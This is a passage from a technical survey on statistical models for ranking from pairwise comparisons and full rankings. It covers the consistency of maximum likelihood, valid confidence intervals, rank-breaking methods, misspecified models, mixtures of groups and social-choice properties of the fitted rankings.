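The theorem is most useful for graphs that are well connected but uneven. In most sports, a few famous players have far more opponents than the rest. Earlier bounds, including that of Li and colleagues, get worse as the ratio between the largest and smallest numbers of opponents grows, so extra matches for the famous players can appear harmful under these bounds.

Han and colleagues let each pair be compared with its own probability p_ij, the smallest of which is p_min. If the utility range is bounded and n·p_min grows faster than (log n)², maximum likelihood is uniformly consistent, however much larger the other probabilities are. For 10,000 alternatives, (log n)² is about 85, which is roughly nine times the connectivity threshold but much less than the 781 opponents from the chaining proof.

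Adding a resistor to a network can never increase the effective resistance between any two points, a principle due to Lord Rayleigh. It can never lower λ₂ either. A random graph whose pairs meet with unequal probabilities contains a uniform random graph in which every pair meets with probability p_min, so it is at least as well connected.

This result does not apply if some pairs can never be compared, because p_min is then zero. The general theorem may still apply, since it depends on λ₂ and not on any particular pair.

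### A bias that more opponents do not remove

One might hope that the second term in the bound is only a weakness of the proof, but Han and colleagues give an example where the actual error includes it. Alternatives 1 and 2 each meet all the n − 2 others L times, and no other pairs meet. A test with two questions and many students has this structure. The true utilities are log 2 for alternative 1, −log 2 for alternative 2 and 0 for the others. The error in the estimated gap between 1 and 2 is then approximately

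3·Z/√((n − 2)·L) + 3/(4L),

where Z is a standard normal variable. Adding more alternatives makes the first part smaller but leaves the second part unchanged.

The second part is a bias that exaggerates the gap. Each of the other alternatives has only 2L comparisons, so its estimated utility is very noisy. The logistic function flattens as the difference in utility grows, so this noise lowers the predicted number of wins for alternative 1. The fit has to match alternative 1's actual number of wins, so it places alternative 1 too high. For the same reason, it places alternative 2 too low.

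In the extreme case of L = 1, the error persists however large n becomes. Opponents that beat both 1 and 2, or lose to both, have no finite estimate and provide no information about the gap. The rest beat one and lose to the other, so the fit puts them exactly halfway between 1 and 2. Among them, the odds that 1 won and 2 lost are e^(u₁ − u₂), but the fit equates these odds with e raised to half the estimated gap. The estimated gap therefore approaches twice the true one, 2.77 instead of 1.39. Neyman and Scott described this kind of failure, which occurs here because each new alternative adds an unknown but only two comparisons.

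Simulations with 2,048 alternatives matched the formula. The average error fell as 1/L when L was well below 201, where the bias dominates, and as 1/√L when L was well above 201.

### When confidence intervals are valid

If the error in an estimated gap is approximately normal, a 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For Bradley-Terry, the standard error is the square root of the effective resistance, calculated with the estimated utilities. In the example with 100 equal alternatives, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.55 for any pair in the complete graph and plus or minus 5.5 for the two ends of the path.

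Such an interval is justified only if the bias is small compared with the standard error, which consistency alone does not guarantee. In the two-question example with 2,048 alternatives and L = 20, the standard error is 0.015 and the bias is 0.0375, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true gap only about 28% of the time.

Han and colleagues prove that the normal approximation holds for a pair if its standard error is large compared with (log n)²/λ₂, which means that

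λ₂²·R(i,j) must grow faster than (log n)⁴.

The utility range must again stay bounded. This condition is hardest to meet for the pairs with the most accurate estimates, because their standard errors are the smallest. In one simulation with 8,192 alternatives, most had about 68 opponents, and 20 of them received more and more extra comparisons. The average error among these 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but their intervals contained the true gap much less than 95% of the time. Intervals for the other alternatives remained accurate. Han and colleagues suggest that such well-measured pairs may need a bias correction but leave an exact method to future work.

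If all alternatives have similar numbers of opponents, normality holds under weaker conditions. Simons and Yao proved this for complete graphs. *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2021) proves it for random graphs in which np only has to exceed some power of log n, by leaving out two alternatives at a time. Another approach that Fang and colleagues describe works down to the connectivity threshold but needs at least (n·log n)² comparisons of each compared pair, which is 8.5 billion per pair for 10,000 alternatives.

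Intervals can also be accurate where the general theorem does not apply. In the 2026 paper's simulations of random graphs, utilities were spread over a range of 3 and each alternative had between 34 and 96 opponents. The intervals contained the true gap about 95% of the time, but the largest error over all pairs was 4.08 with 2,048 alternatives and 2.31 with 16,384. Normally distributed errors can therefore be large, and the estimate for the worst of millions of pairs can be far off even if the typical interval is reliable.

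The same paper simulated results on a real schedule of 124,005 tennis matches among 1,076 men from 1980 to 2024, with 21 to 1,503 matches per player. If we weight each match by its information, λ₂ is about 2 in this network, while (log n)² is 49, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Still, the intervals for nine selected pairs contained the true gap in 93.6% to 96.4% of simulations, even though four of these pairs had never played each other. The part of the error that the normal approximation ignores was at most about a tenth of the standard error.

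These guarantees apply to a pair chosen before seeing the results. Suppose all 100 alternatives in the complete graph are equal, and we pick the ones with the highest and lowest estimates. Their estimated gap is about 1.0 on average by chance, so an interval of plus or minus 0.55 would wrongly exclude zero. Intervals for an alternative's position in the ranking raise a similar problem, since the position depends on all the estimates. Fang and colleagues describe bootstrap methods for constructing these intervals by simulating the errors of all the estimates together.

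## Turning full rankings into pairs

Many datasets contain whole rankings instead of single comparisons, such as voters' rankings of candidates or the finishing order of a horse race. A ranking of ten alternatives implies 45 pairwise results. Rank breaking means cutting each ranking into pairs, keeping all or some of them, and fitting a pairwise model as if the results were independent. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013).

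The main reason to break rankings into pairs is speed. With normal noise, the probability of a ranking of ten alternatives is a nine-dimensional integral, whereas the probability for a pair takes only one value of the normal distribution function. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, compared rank breaking with an algorithm that maximises the likelihood of the full rankings by simulation. For 200 rankings of five alternatives, the simulation took about 17 minutes longer.

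### Neighbours in a ranking

Let a, b and c have strengths 3, 2 and 1 in a Plackett-Luce model. The model fills the places from the top, so the six rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability | In sixtieths |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3/6 × 2/3 | 1/3 | 20 |
| a, c, b | 3/6 × 1/3 | 1/6 | 10 |
| b, a, c | 2/6 × 3/4 | 1/4 | 15 |
| b, c, a | 2/6 × 1/4 | 1/12 | 5 |
| c, a, b | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 | 6 |
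| c, b, a | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 | 4 |

The true odds for a over b are 3 to 2, or 1.5. If we use every pair in every ranking, a is above b in 36 of every 60 rankings and below it in the other 24, which gives odds of exactly 1.5.

Now suppose we keep only pairs of neighbours, so that a ranking a, b, c yields "a beats b" and "b beats c" but not "a beats c". Then a is directly above b in 26/60 of the rankings and directly below b in 19/60, so the odds of a over b are 26/19, or 1.37, instead of 1.5. The odds for the other two pairs are also too close to even, at 1.79 instead of 2 for b over c and 2.27 instead of 3 for a over c. As the number of rankings grows, a Bradley-Terry fit to these pairs converges to strengths in the ratio 2.34 to 1.74 to 1.

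The error arises because whether two alternatives are neighbours depends partly on which of them won. When a comes first, b is second with probability 2/3. When b comes first, a is second with probability 3/4, because a is stronger than b. Keeping only neighbouring pairs therefore retains a larger share of b's wins than of a's, and the odds of a beating b in the top two places fall from 1.5 to 1.33. When c comes first, a and b are always neighbours, so the odds stay at 1.5. Pooling the two cases gives odds of 1.37.

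Comparing only first place with last has the opposite bias. For a and b, it keeps only the rankings a, c, b and b, c, a, which have probabilities 1/6 and 1/12, so the odds for a over b rise to 2.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that a breaking is consistent for Plackett-Luce exactly when, for every two alternatives, the odds in the selected pairs match the model's odds. Selecting only pairs of neighbours in each ranking meets this condition only if all the strengths are equal.

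### Breakings that work for Plackett-Luce

If we compare the top alternative with each of the others, a beats b whenever a comes first, which has probability 1/2, and b beats a with probability 1/3. The odds of a beating b are exactly 1.5. Comparing second place with third also gives odds of 1.5, since the rankings c, a, b and c, b, a have probabilities 1/10 and 1/15.

At every place, as long as neither a nor b has been ranked yet, the odds are 3 to 2 that the next place goes to a rather than b, whatever other alternatives remain. We can therefore compare the alternative in any place with every alternative below it. The loser may finish anywhere further down, so these comparisons don't select pairs by the loser's place.

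Each place gives the right odds by itself, so we can also weight the places differently or leave some out. Zhao and Xia prove that a breaking is consistent for Plackett-Luce if and only if, for each place, it gives equal weight to the comparisons with all later places. Azari Soufiani and colleagues had proved the same result in 2014 for breakings that either keep or drop each pair of places. The last step of both proofs rules out a breaking that treats the first and last places differently from the rest. Subtracting a consistent breaking from it leaves a breaking that compares only the first place with the last, which is inconsistent.

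The 2014 paper also covers mirrored Gumbel noise. A model with this noise fills the ranking from the bottom up, so each alternative has to be compared with all those ranked above it. If the strengths are again 3, 2 and 1, comparing the top alternative with the rest gives odds of 1.57 for a over b, while comparing the bottom one with the rest gives the correct 1.5. The Gumbel and mirrored Gumbel models therefore need different breakings, even though their pairwise probabilities are identical.

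If we keep only one pair of places, the last two are the right choice for Plackett-Luce and the first two for its mirror image. (An example in the 2014 paper has these the wrong way round, but its theorems agree with the calculation above.)

### Symmetric noise needs every pair

Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a has utility 1 while b and c have utility 0. The true odds for a over b are 3.17. We estimate 3.46 if we only compare first place with the other two, and 2.24 if we only compare second place with third. The errors cancel only when we weight all three pairs of places equally.

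Zhao and Xia prove that this holds generally. If each alternative's noise is symmetric, and at least one alternative has noise with tails lighter than exponential, then a breaking is consistent if and only if it uses all pairs of places with equal weight. The proof begins with three alternatives. Let x be the weight on first place against second, y the weight on second against third, and z the weight on first against third.

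1. Turning every ranking upside down exchanges winners and losers, and mirrors the noise. If the weights x, y and z are consistent for some noise, then y, x and z are consistent for its mirror image. Symmetric noise is its own mirror image, so both sets of weights are consistent for it.
2. Adding two consistent breakings gives another. The sum here has weights x + y, x + y and 2z, so it differs from an equal weighting only in the first place against the last.
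3. Equal weights are consistent, so any difference that remains after subtracting them would have to be consistent too. But the first place against the last never works alone. If a competes with two equal rivals, it gives the right odds only when a is as likely to finish last as first. Hence x + y = 2z.

If we can only keep or drop each pair, x + y = 2z forces all three weights to be equal. This is why the 2014 version of the theorem has no condition on the tails. With fractional weights, the equation has other solutions, such as x = 2, y = 0 and z = 1. Zhao and Xia use the tail condition to exclude them.

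The condition is that the slope of the log density decreases steadily from left to right and tends to infinity toward the far left. For standard normal noise, the slope at −x is x, so the condition holds. For logistic or Laplace noise of scale 1, the slope never exceeds 1, so the condition fails.

The tails matter when a is far better than b and c, which are equal. The weights 2, 0 and 1 could give the right odds at every gap between a and the other two only if, as the gap grows, a became four times as likely to finish second as last. With normal noise, that ratio is 2.2 at a gap of 1, 4.8 at 2 and 10.6 at 3, and it grows without limit. Light tails make a very bad draw for a so rare that when a loses, it nearly always loses to just one rival that had a good draw.

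The tail condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If all three alternatives have the same Laplace noise of scale 1, the ratio still grows without limit, by about 1.2 for each unit of the gap, so the argument works. The theorem also allows the noise to differ in shape between alternatives, but the proof of this step treats b and c as interchangeable, which requires those two to have the same noise.

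For longer rankings, Zhao and Xia place one alternative so far above or below the others that it almost always comes first or last. The remaining places then form a shorter ranking, to which the result already applies.

### The order survives

An inconsistent breaking can still give the right order. If all alternatives have the same log-concave noise, then two alternatives are more likely to fill any two given places with the better one higher than with the worse one higher. Any selection of pairs by place therefore keeps the majorities correct, as in the 3-2-1 example, where only the distances were wrong.

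This casts some doubt on how the 2014 paper explains the results of its experiment with normal noise and 200 rankings of five alternatives. Comparing only the top three places with everything below them put about 15% more of the pairs in the wrong order than using all pairs did, and Azari Soufiani and colleagues attribute the difference to inconsistency. But the alternatives had the same noise and similar utilities, so the bias should have changed all the distances by nearly the same factor, which would not change the order.

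### Weights between alternatives

We can also weight pairs by which alternatives they contain, regardless of their places in the ranking. Zhao and Xia show that consistency then requires two more conditions. The pairs with positive weight must connect all the alternatives, for the same reason that a comparison graph must be connected. The weights must also be symmetric, so that a's wins over b count as much as b's wins over a. If a and b were equally likely to beat each other but a's wins counted double, the fitted odds of a beating b would be 2 to 1.

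Within these limits, we can choose any weights and even ignore some pairs of alternatives. Ignoring pairs does no harm because we can choose which ones to ignore before seeing any rankings, whereas an alternative's place in a ranking is part of the result.

### Accuracy and running time

The pairs from one ranking are not independent. With a consistent breaking, this dependence does not bias the estimates in large samples, but it makes standard errors that assume independence too small. Among ten equal alternatives, the number that a given one beats is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its variance is 8.25. Nine independent comparisons would give a variance of 2.25, so the standard errors are too small by a factor of √(8.25/2.25), or about 1.9. Zhao and Xia give a formula that corrects this by using the variance between whole rankings.

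Equal weights also waste some information under Plackett-Luce. In a ranking of ten alternatives, they count first place nine times, once for each loser, although all nine results come from one choice. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, divide the weight of each place by the number of alternatives below it. With ten equally good alternatives, equal weights need about 15% more rankings than maximum likelihood to reach the same accuracy, and Khetan and Oh's weights need about 3% more.

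Zhao and Xia compared several methods on simulated rankings of 10 alternatives, with utilities drawn between 0 and 5, and averaged the results over 50,000 trials. For Plackett-Luce, they used three methods:

- Khetan and Oh's breaking
- the same breaking followed by a second fit that gives more weight to pairs of alternatives with similar estimated utilities
- two rounds of an algorithm by Maystre and Grossglauser that works with whole rankings

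With many rankings, Maystre and Grossglauser's algorithm was the most accurate and the slowest, Khetan and Oh's breaking was the fastest and the least accurate, and the reweighted version came between them on both measures. For normal noise, maximising the pairwise likelihood over all pairs was both faster and more accurate than the 2014 method, which matches pairwise frequencies.

Using fewer places also saves time. Counting every pair in n rankings of m alternatives takes on the order of m²n steps, but comparing only the first few places with everything below them takes on the order of mn steps. In the 2013 experiments with 100 Plackett-Luce rankings of ten alternatives, each extra place up to the seventh reduced the error significantly and increased the running time.

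### Partial rankings

People often report only part of a ranking. Suppose that in the 3-2-1 example each person names only the worst of the three alternatives, so we know that the other two beat it. The worst is b in 16/60 of the rankings and a in 9/60, so the odds for a over b in the resulting pairs are 16/9, or about 1.78, instead of 1.5. Using every available pair is consistent for complete rankings but not here, because the comparison between the top two alternatives is missing, and which two those are depends on the ranking itself.

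Maximum likelihood would handle such data correctly, but it can be slow. If a person reports only which alternative came tenth and which nine came above it, but not their order, the likelihood of that report is a sum over the 9! = 362,880 possible orders of those nine.

Khetan and Oh keep only the comparisons that are valid for Plackett-Luce. They look for separators, meaning alternatives for which we know whether each of the others is above or below, with at least one below. They then compare each separator with everything below it. Suppose someone's answers imply that

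- a is above b and d
- b is above c
- c and d are both above e
- e is above f

These answers imply 13 pairwise results. Only a and e are separators, since we don't know whether d is above b or c, and f has nothing below it. The method therefore keeps six of the 13 results, a against each of the other five and e against f. When people name only the worst alternative, there is no separator, so the method cannot use their answers.

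Any positive weights on the separators give a consistent estimate. With weights of one divided by the number of alternatives below, which are 1/5 and 1 in this example, Khetan and Oh prove that the root-mean-square error is at most a constant times

√(d·log d / S),

where d is the number of alternatives and S the total number of separators in all the answers. The constant depends on the utility range, on how well the sets of alternatives connect, and on how near the bottom the separators lie. The theorem also assumes that the survey fixes in advance which places people report. It does not cover people who stop ranking when they no longer have a clear preference.

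When each person reports only place p, the upper bound on the squared error of rank breaking is about p times the lower bound for any unbiased estimator, ignoring logarithmic factors. The actual loss of accuracy may be smaller, because either bound may be loose.

They also simulated 1,024 alternatives, with 128 offered to each person. When people reported eight randomly chosen places, the squared error of the consistent breaking fell in inverse proportion to the number of people, but the error of a breaking that used the same number of arbitrary pairs did not. With few people, an inconsistent breaking could be more accurate because it had less variance. When people ranked only their favourites, the consistent breaking was as accurate as maximum likelihood. Spreading the reported places over the whole ranking gave better estimates than asking only about the top, because weak alternatives rarely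 appear at the top.

### Gains from larger choice sets

Khetan and Oh's bound counts a choice from among ten alternatives as one observation, the same as a choice between two. Vojnović and Yun show that whether a larger set really adds little depends on the shape of the noise. They study people who choose the best of k randomly selected alternatives. If each alternative's noise has distribution function G and density g, the key quantity is

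J = ∫ g(x)²·G(x)^(k−2) dx,

which measures how much an alternative's chance of being chosen rises when its lead over one rival grows. For alternatives with similar utilities, the mean squared error is proportional to 1/(k³·(k − 1)·J²).

The table uses this formula to show how many pairwise comparisons one choice is worth when all utilities are equal.

| Size of the choice set | Gumbel | Laplace | Normal | Uniform |
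|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 2.20 | 2.66 | 3.91 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 2.21 | 4.13 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.02 | 9.98 | 1,263 |

With Gumbel noise, a choice from k alternatives is never worth more than two pairwise comparisons, however large k is. With uniform noise, its value grows roughly as k²/8. Vojnović and Yun prove that the value cannot grow faster than order k² for any noise with a bounded density.

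The difference comes from how the spacing of the highest draws changes as the set grows, as it does with Yellott's extra servings of coffee, tea and milk. With uniform noise, the highest draws crowd together near the upper limit, so even a tiny advantage in utility decides the choice. With Gumbel or Laplace noise, the gap between the two highest draws hardly changes, so a small advantage matters no more than before. Normal noise lies between these cases because its highest draws move closer together very slowly.

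In a simulation with ten equal alternatives and 100 choices, the error levelled off with Gumbel noise and kept falling with uniform noise, as the theory predicts.

Under the Plackett-Luce model with equal utilities, one full ranking of ten alternatives contains 45 pairs but gives about as much information as 14 independent pairwise comparisons.

Vojnović and Yun also analyse two ways of breaking a single choice under the Luce rule into pairs. One compares the chosen alternative with all the others, and the other compares it with one loser picked at random. Both are consistent, and for a fixed set size their error bounds match the bound for maximum likelihood up to a constant. When utilities are equal, using one random loser gives exactly as much information as one pairwise comparison, so it loses at most half the information in the choice.

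### Rankings on sparse designs

The theorems on which places to compare assume a fixed set of alternatives. In *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, Han and Xu (2023) let the number of alternatives grow. They prove uniform consistency and asymptotic normality for estimators that maximise the full likelihood, a marginal likelihood or a quasi-likelihood, and they discuss how much accuracy is lost with the methods that need less computation. Rank breaking is a quasi-likelihood method because it multiplies pairwise probabilities as if the pairs were independent.

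The results hold for fixed comparison designs that are sufficiently well connected. A design is represented as a hypergraph, whose edges can join more than two alternatives, so a race between eight horses is one edge joining eight alternatives. The results also hold for random designs in which some sets of alternatives are compared more often than others, including designs where the alternatives form communities.

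*High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds covariates that can change from race to race, such as a horse's recent results. Each horse has its own utility, and each covariate has one effect that all horses share. There may be more covariates than races, but only a few, at most k, have any effect.

Liu and colleagues show that the model is identified if and only if the hypergraph is connected and every set of 2k covariates is linearly independent after removing everything that fixed differences between horses could explain. The number is 2k because two competing explanations with k covariates each can involve 2k different covariates. A covariate that never changes for any horse, such as year of birth, fails the condition because the horses' own utilities can account for its effect.

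To state this condition, they also split each race into pairs by comparing one reference horse with each of the others. They choose the reference horse by an ordering that does not depend on the results, so the pairs are not selected by finishing place.

Their estimator subtracts a penalty proportional to the total size of the covariate effects from the log-likelihood, which sets many of the effects to zero. If races have a bounded number of horses and the covariates satisfy further conditions, it is uniformly consistent for both the utilities and the effects, provided that

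D²·log n / h

goes to zero as the number of horses n grows. Here h measures the weakest split of the horses into two groups, as the number of races that cross the split divided by the size of the smaller group. D is the largest number of steps that a chaining argument needs, of the kind that Han and colleagues used for pairs in 2020. If D is of order log n and every split has races in proportion to the smaller group, each horse needs more than about (log n)³ races, the same order as in that earlier result. If the effects that are not zero are also large enough, the estimator identifies exactly which covariates matter.

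## What happens when the fitted model is wrong

Most of the error bounds in the last few sections assume that the fitted F is the true one. In practice, people often choose a logistic or normal curve for convenience. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and Scrabble, and rejected it on all of them. A wrong F generally gives wrong distances, as an earlier section showed. The order can still be right, depending on which pairs are compared.

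### Equal schedules protect the order

Suppose we compare every pair equally often, the data are unlimited, and the true model is a common-noise model with any strictly increasing F. A Bradley-Terry fit then gives the right order.

1. Win totals are in the true order. Under common noise, if i has a higher utility than j, it beats every shared opponent more often than j does. Since i also wins most of its comparisons with j, i wins more in total.
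2. Bradley-Terry ranks by win totals. Its fitted utilities v make each alternative's expected wins equal its actual wins W_i. If we count one comparison per pair and add half a win for each alternative against itself, this means

W_i + 1/2 = Σ L(v_i − v_k),

where L is the logistic function and the sum runs over all alternatives k, including i. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of v_i for every alternative, so more wins always mean a higher fitted utility.

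The second step holds for any results on an equal schedule, provided the estimate is finite, so anyone who wants only the order can count wins instead of fitting the model. Tang and colleagues extend the argument to schedules in which some players are more active than others, as long as the frequency of each pairing is the product of the two players' activity levels, which means that all players face the same mix of opponents.

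An equal schedule also prevents some ranking errors in a Thurstone fit, even though the fit does not match win totals. This follows from a theorem in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020). Suppose a beats b more often than b beats a, and a has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other alternative. Maximum likelihood then never ranks b above a, whatever strictly increasing F we fit. If it did, exchanging their fitted utilities would pair the larger counts with the larger probabilities in every comparison involving a or b. This would raise the likelihood, contradicting the assumption that it was already at its maximum.

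With equal schedules and common noise, the better of any two alternatives meets this condition. So Bradley-Terry and Thurstone, which ranked the ends of a path in opposite orders in an earlier section, would have agreed if all six pairs had been compared equally often.

### Uneven schedules

If i and k meet m_ik times, the Bradley-Terry equations become

Σ m_ik·P(i beats k) = Σ m_ik·L(v_i − v_k).

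The right-hand side is now a different function for each alternative, because each has its own set of opponents. An alternative can win often because its opponents are weak. The fitted model corrects for this using the logistic curve, so the correction is wrong if the true curve has another shape.

Tang and colleagues give an example with five players, numbered from best to worst, whose true probabilities satisfy strong transitivity. Only four pairs meet, and they form the path 1–2–4–5–3. Player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of games, 4 beats 5 in 51%, and 3 beats 5 in 99%. In the fitted Bradley-Terry model, player 2's score is only 0.89 above player 5's, while player 3's is 4.60 above it. The model therefore predicts that 3 would beat 2 about 98% of the time, although the true probability that 2 beats 3 is 60%.

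More games on the same schedule make these wrong estimates look more certain. With 10,000 simulated games, the bootstrap intervals were 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3. Such intervals measure only variation due to chance, so they don't show whether the model is wrong.

An uneven schedule does little harm when the model is right. The theorem by Han and colleagues, discussed in an earlier section, covers very uneven schedules, but only if the Bradley-Terry model is true. Real schedules are often uneven in a way that matters. In the data that Tang and colleagues studied, stronger players tended to meet stronger opponents, and the correlation between the two players' ratings was 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.40 in chess and 0.19 in tennis.

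### Counting wins

If the schedule is balanced, we can drop F. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse ranking alternatives by their number of wins. They define an alternative's score as its probability of beating a randomly chosen one, and they don't restrict the pairwise probabilities. Each pair has r chances to be compared, and each chance leads to a comparison with the same probability p.

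To find the best k of n alternatives, counting needs a large enough gap between the scores of the kth and the next. If this gap is at least

8·√(log n/(npr)),

counting finds the right set with probability at least 1 − 1/n¹⁴. The expected win totals of two alternatives differ by npr times the gap in their scores, while chance changes the difference by an amount of order √(npr). The logarithm allows for the many pairs of alternatives that chance could reverse.

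In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the constant 8 is replaced by 1/7, every method fails with probability at least 1/7 on some set of probabilities, even if we know that Bradley-Terry is true. The constants differ by a factor of 56, or about 3,100 in the number of comparisons, so the theorem gives the right rate but not a practical sample size. With 100 alternatives and a gap of 0.1 between the 25th and 26th scores, it requires 295 comparisons of every pair. A full ranking requires a gap between every two neighbouring scores. Among 100 alternatives, some neighbours must have scores within 0.01 of each other, which raises the requirement to about 29,000 comparisons per pair.

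In simulations with 500 alternatives, Shah and Wainwright compared counting with Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley-Terry data. Both found the top 125 when the data came from Bradley-Terry or Thurstone. When a single alternative broke the Bradley-Terry pattern, counting still succeeded and Spectral MLE failed. The failure came from the algorithm and does not show that a Bradley-Terry fit is fragile. Every pair was compared equally often in these simulations, so an exact maximum likelihood fit would have ranked the alternatives by total wins, as counting does.

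Ranking players by counting their wins depends heavily on a balanced schedule. If a league always matches players of equal strength, everyone wins about half their games, and the totals don't distinguish strong players from weak ones. Shah and Wainwright leave open the case in which only specific pairs meet. When the schedule is uneven, we need a model to adjust for the strength of each player's opponents, so the ranking depends on that model.

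Even with a balanced schedule, counting and Bradley-Terry can rank the alternatives wrongly if we assume only symmetric noise. Suppose a beats b 51% of the time, a beats c 51% and b beats c 99%. Symmetric noise implies the order a, b, c. But b's two win probabilities sum to 1.48 and a's to 1.02, so both methods rank b first. The first step of the proof above fails because the noise differs between pairs, which lets a do worse than b against c despite ranking higher.

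### Graded answers

Some surveys ask how strongly a person prefers one alternative to another. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove that counting "strongly prefer A" and "slightly prefer A" equally, as wins for A, can improve the ranking even though this discards information. In their model, the probability that the ranking is wrong falls exponentially as answers accumulate, and it falls faster with plain wins and losses than with graded scores.

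In this model, the probability of an answer is proportional to the product of two factors. One depends on which alternative wins and on the utility gap, and the other depends only on the strength of the answer. Strength is therefore independent of the gap, and including it in the score adds only noise. For example, suppose the better alternative wins 60% of the time, and 30% of all answers are strong and count double. Adding up the graded scores then takes about 13% more comparisons than counting wins to give an equally reliable order.

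The conclusion reverses if people answer more strongly when the utility gap is larger. If each comparison gives a normally distributed margin whose mean is the gap, counting wins takes about 57% more comparisons than averaging the margins when the alternatives are close. Larger margins are rarer in the data Xu and colleagues use to support their model, which include basketball scores and film ratings, but normally distributed margins would show the same pattern, so it doesn't distinguish the two models. Choosing between the two methods requires checking whether strong answers are more common for lopsided pairs.

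### When people disagree

Many datasets pool answers from people with different tastes. Suppose 60% of people prefer x to y by 2 and the other 40% prefer y to x by 5, and that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model. The majority choose x 88% of the time and the minority choose y 99.3% of the time. If everyone answers equally often, x wins

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 53%

of the pooled comparisons. But y has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8. Each person's noise is symmetric, but the pooled noise is not, because it includes the differences between people.

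Strengthening the minority's preference hardly changes the result. If they preferred y by 50 instead of 5, x would still win 52.8% of the comparisons, because the minority already choose y almost every time. Pooled results also depend on how consistently the majority choose x. If the majority preferred x by only 0.5, they would choose it much less consistently, and x would win 38% of comparisons although 60% of people prefer it.

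As in the lottery example, these averages require units comparable between people. Bradley-Terry measures each person's utilities relative to that person's own noise, so a gap of 5 might mean that someone has a strong preference or just that they answer carefully.

Noothigattu and colleagues describe two projects that handled disagreement differently. One asked workers on a crowdsourcing site which of two patients should receive a kidney, pooled all the answers and fitted a single Bradley-Terry model. The other asked people connected with a food charity where donations should go, fitted a separate Thurstone model to each person's answers and combined the predictions by the Borda rule, which awards points according to each alternative's place in a person's ranking. The second approach gives every person's ranking equal weight, but it needs enough answers from each person to fit a model.

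### Separating the groups

If we don't know who gave which answer, we can still try to recover the groups from the pooled probabilities. With two groups that each follow a Bradley-Terry model,

P(i beats j) = q·a_i/(a_i + a_j) + (1 − q)·b_i/(b_i + b_j),

where q is the share of answers from the first group, and a and b are the two groups' strengths. After we fix one strength in each group, n alternatives leave 2n − 1 unknowns. Four alternatives give only six probabilities for seven unknowns, while five give ten for nine, the same count that Thurstone made for his general law.

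Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that five alternatives are enough for the probabilities of all pairs to determine both sets of strengths and the share q, for almost all values of these unknowns. Only the choice of which group to call the first remains open. Multiplying out the fractions turns the model into a system of polynomial equations. Under suitable conditions, such a system has the same number of solutions for almost all parameter values, so they only had to solve one well-chosen case with computer algebra.

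One kind of exception occurs when two equally large groups have exactly opposite tastes, so that b_i = 1/a_i for every alternative. Every pooled probability is then one half, whatever the strengths are, and the data are the same as those from a population that is indifferent to everything. Near such a case the equations do have a unique solution, but small errors in the probabilities can change it greatly. The theorem does not give the number of comparisons needed.

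Recovering 2n − 1 unknowns takes at least that many compared pairs, so a schedule that forms a path or a star, with only n − 1 pairs, is never enough. Recording which answers came from the same person makes the problem easier. Zhang and colleagues note that most earlier methods relied on such records or on rankings of more than two alternatives.

### Majorities and other social-choice properties

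If no single model describes everyone, we can treat maximum likelihood as a voting rule and ask which properties it has. Noothigattu and colleagues study four. The first, Pareto efficiency, is the theorem used above for equal schedules. It also implies that if everyone has a above b in their own common-noise model and answers each pair many times and equally often, the pooled fit ranks a above b, however much people disagree about the other alternatives.

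Monotonicity, the second property, requires that one more win for a over b never lower a or raise b relative to any other alternative. Maximum likelihood satisfies this if F is strictly increasing, log-concave and differentiable. This is difficult to prove because one new result can change every estimate. With three alternatives, the extra win lowers b's utility relative to a's, and c then moves down with b, so a's lead over c does not shrink. Alternatives outside the added comparison can still change places with each other. In one example with four alternatives, extra wins for b over c reverse the order of a and d.

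The third property, pairwise majority consistency, requires the fitted ranking to follow the majorities whenever these form a complete ranking. Maximum likelihood violates it for every F that is strictly increasing, strictly log-concave and differentiable. Suppose a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majorities give the order a, b, c, but Bradley-Terry puts b above a by 0.32. The lopsided win over c raises b's estimate more than the narrow loss to a lowers it.

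For three alternatives with equally many comparisons per pair, we can calculate how often this happens under Bradley-Terry. Let d_ab be a's share of wins against b minus b's share, and define d_ac and d_bc in the same way. By win totals, b ranks above a when

d_bc > 2·d_ab + d_ac.

If the three margins are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this has probability 1/12. The reversal of b and c has the same probability, so the total is 1/6. Noothigattu and colleagues found 16.6% by simulation and 17.8% for the Thurstone model.

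Whether these reversals are mistakes depends on the noise. If the noise has the same distribution for every pair, a 3-to-2 majority could easily be chance, and it makes sense to let stronger evidence override it. If the noise differs between pairs, the 10-to-1 result may only mean that b and c are easy to compare, and with enough data the majorities give the right order. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) follows the majorities. It chooses utilities by linear programming with each majority as a constraint, so if the majorities are consistent, any solution respects them all. This is risky when each pair has only a few comparisons, because a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one.

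The fourth property is separability. If two datasets both rank a above c, the combined dataset should too. Maximum likelihood also fails this. In both of these datasets, a beats c by 6 to 4:

- in the first, c also beats b by 100 to 1
- in the second, b also beats a by 100 to 1

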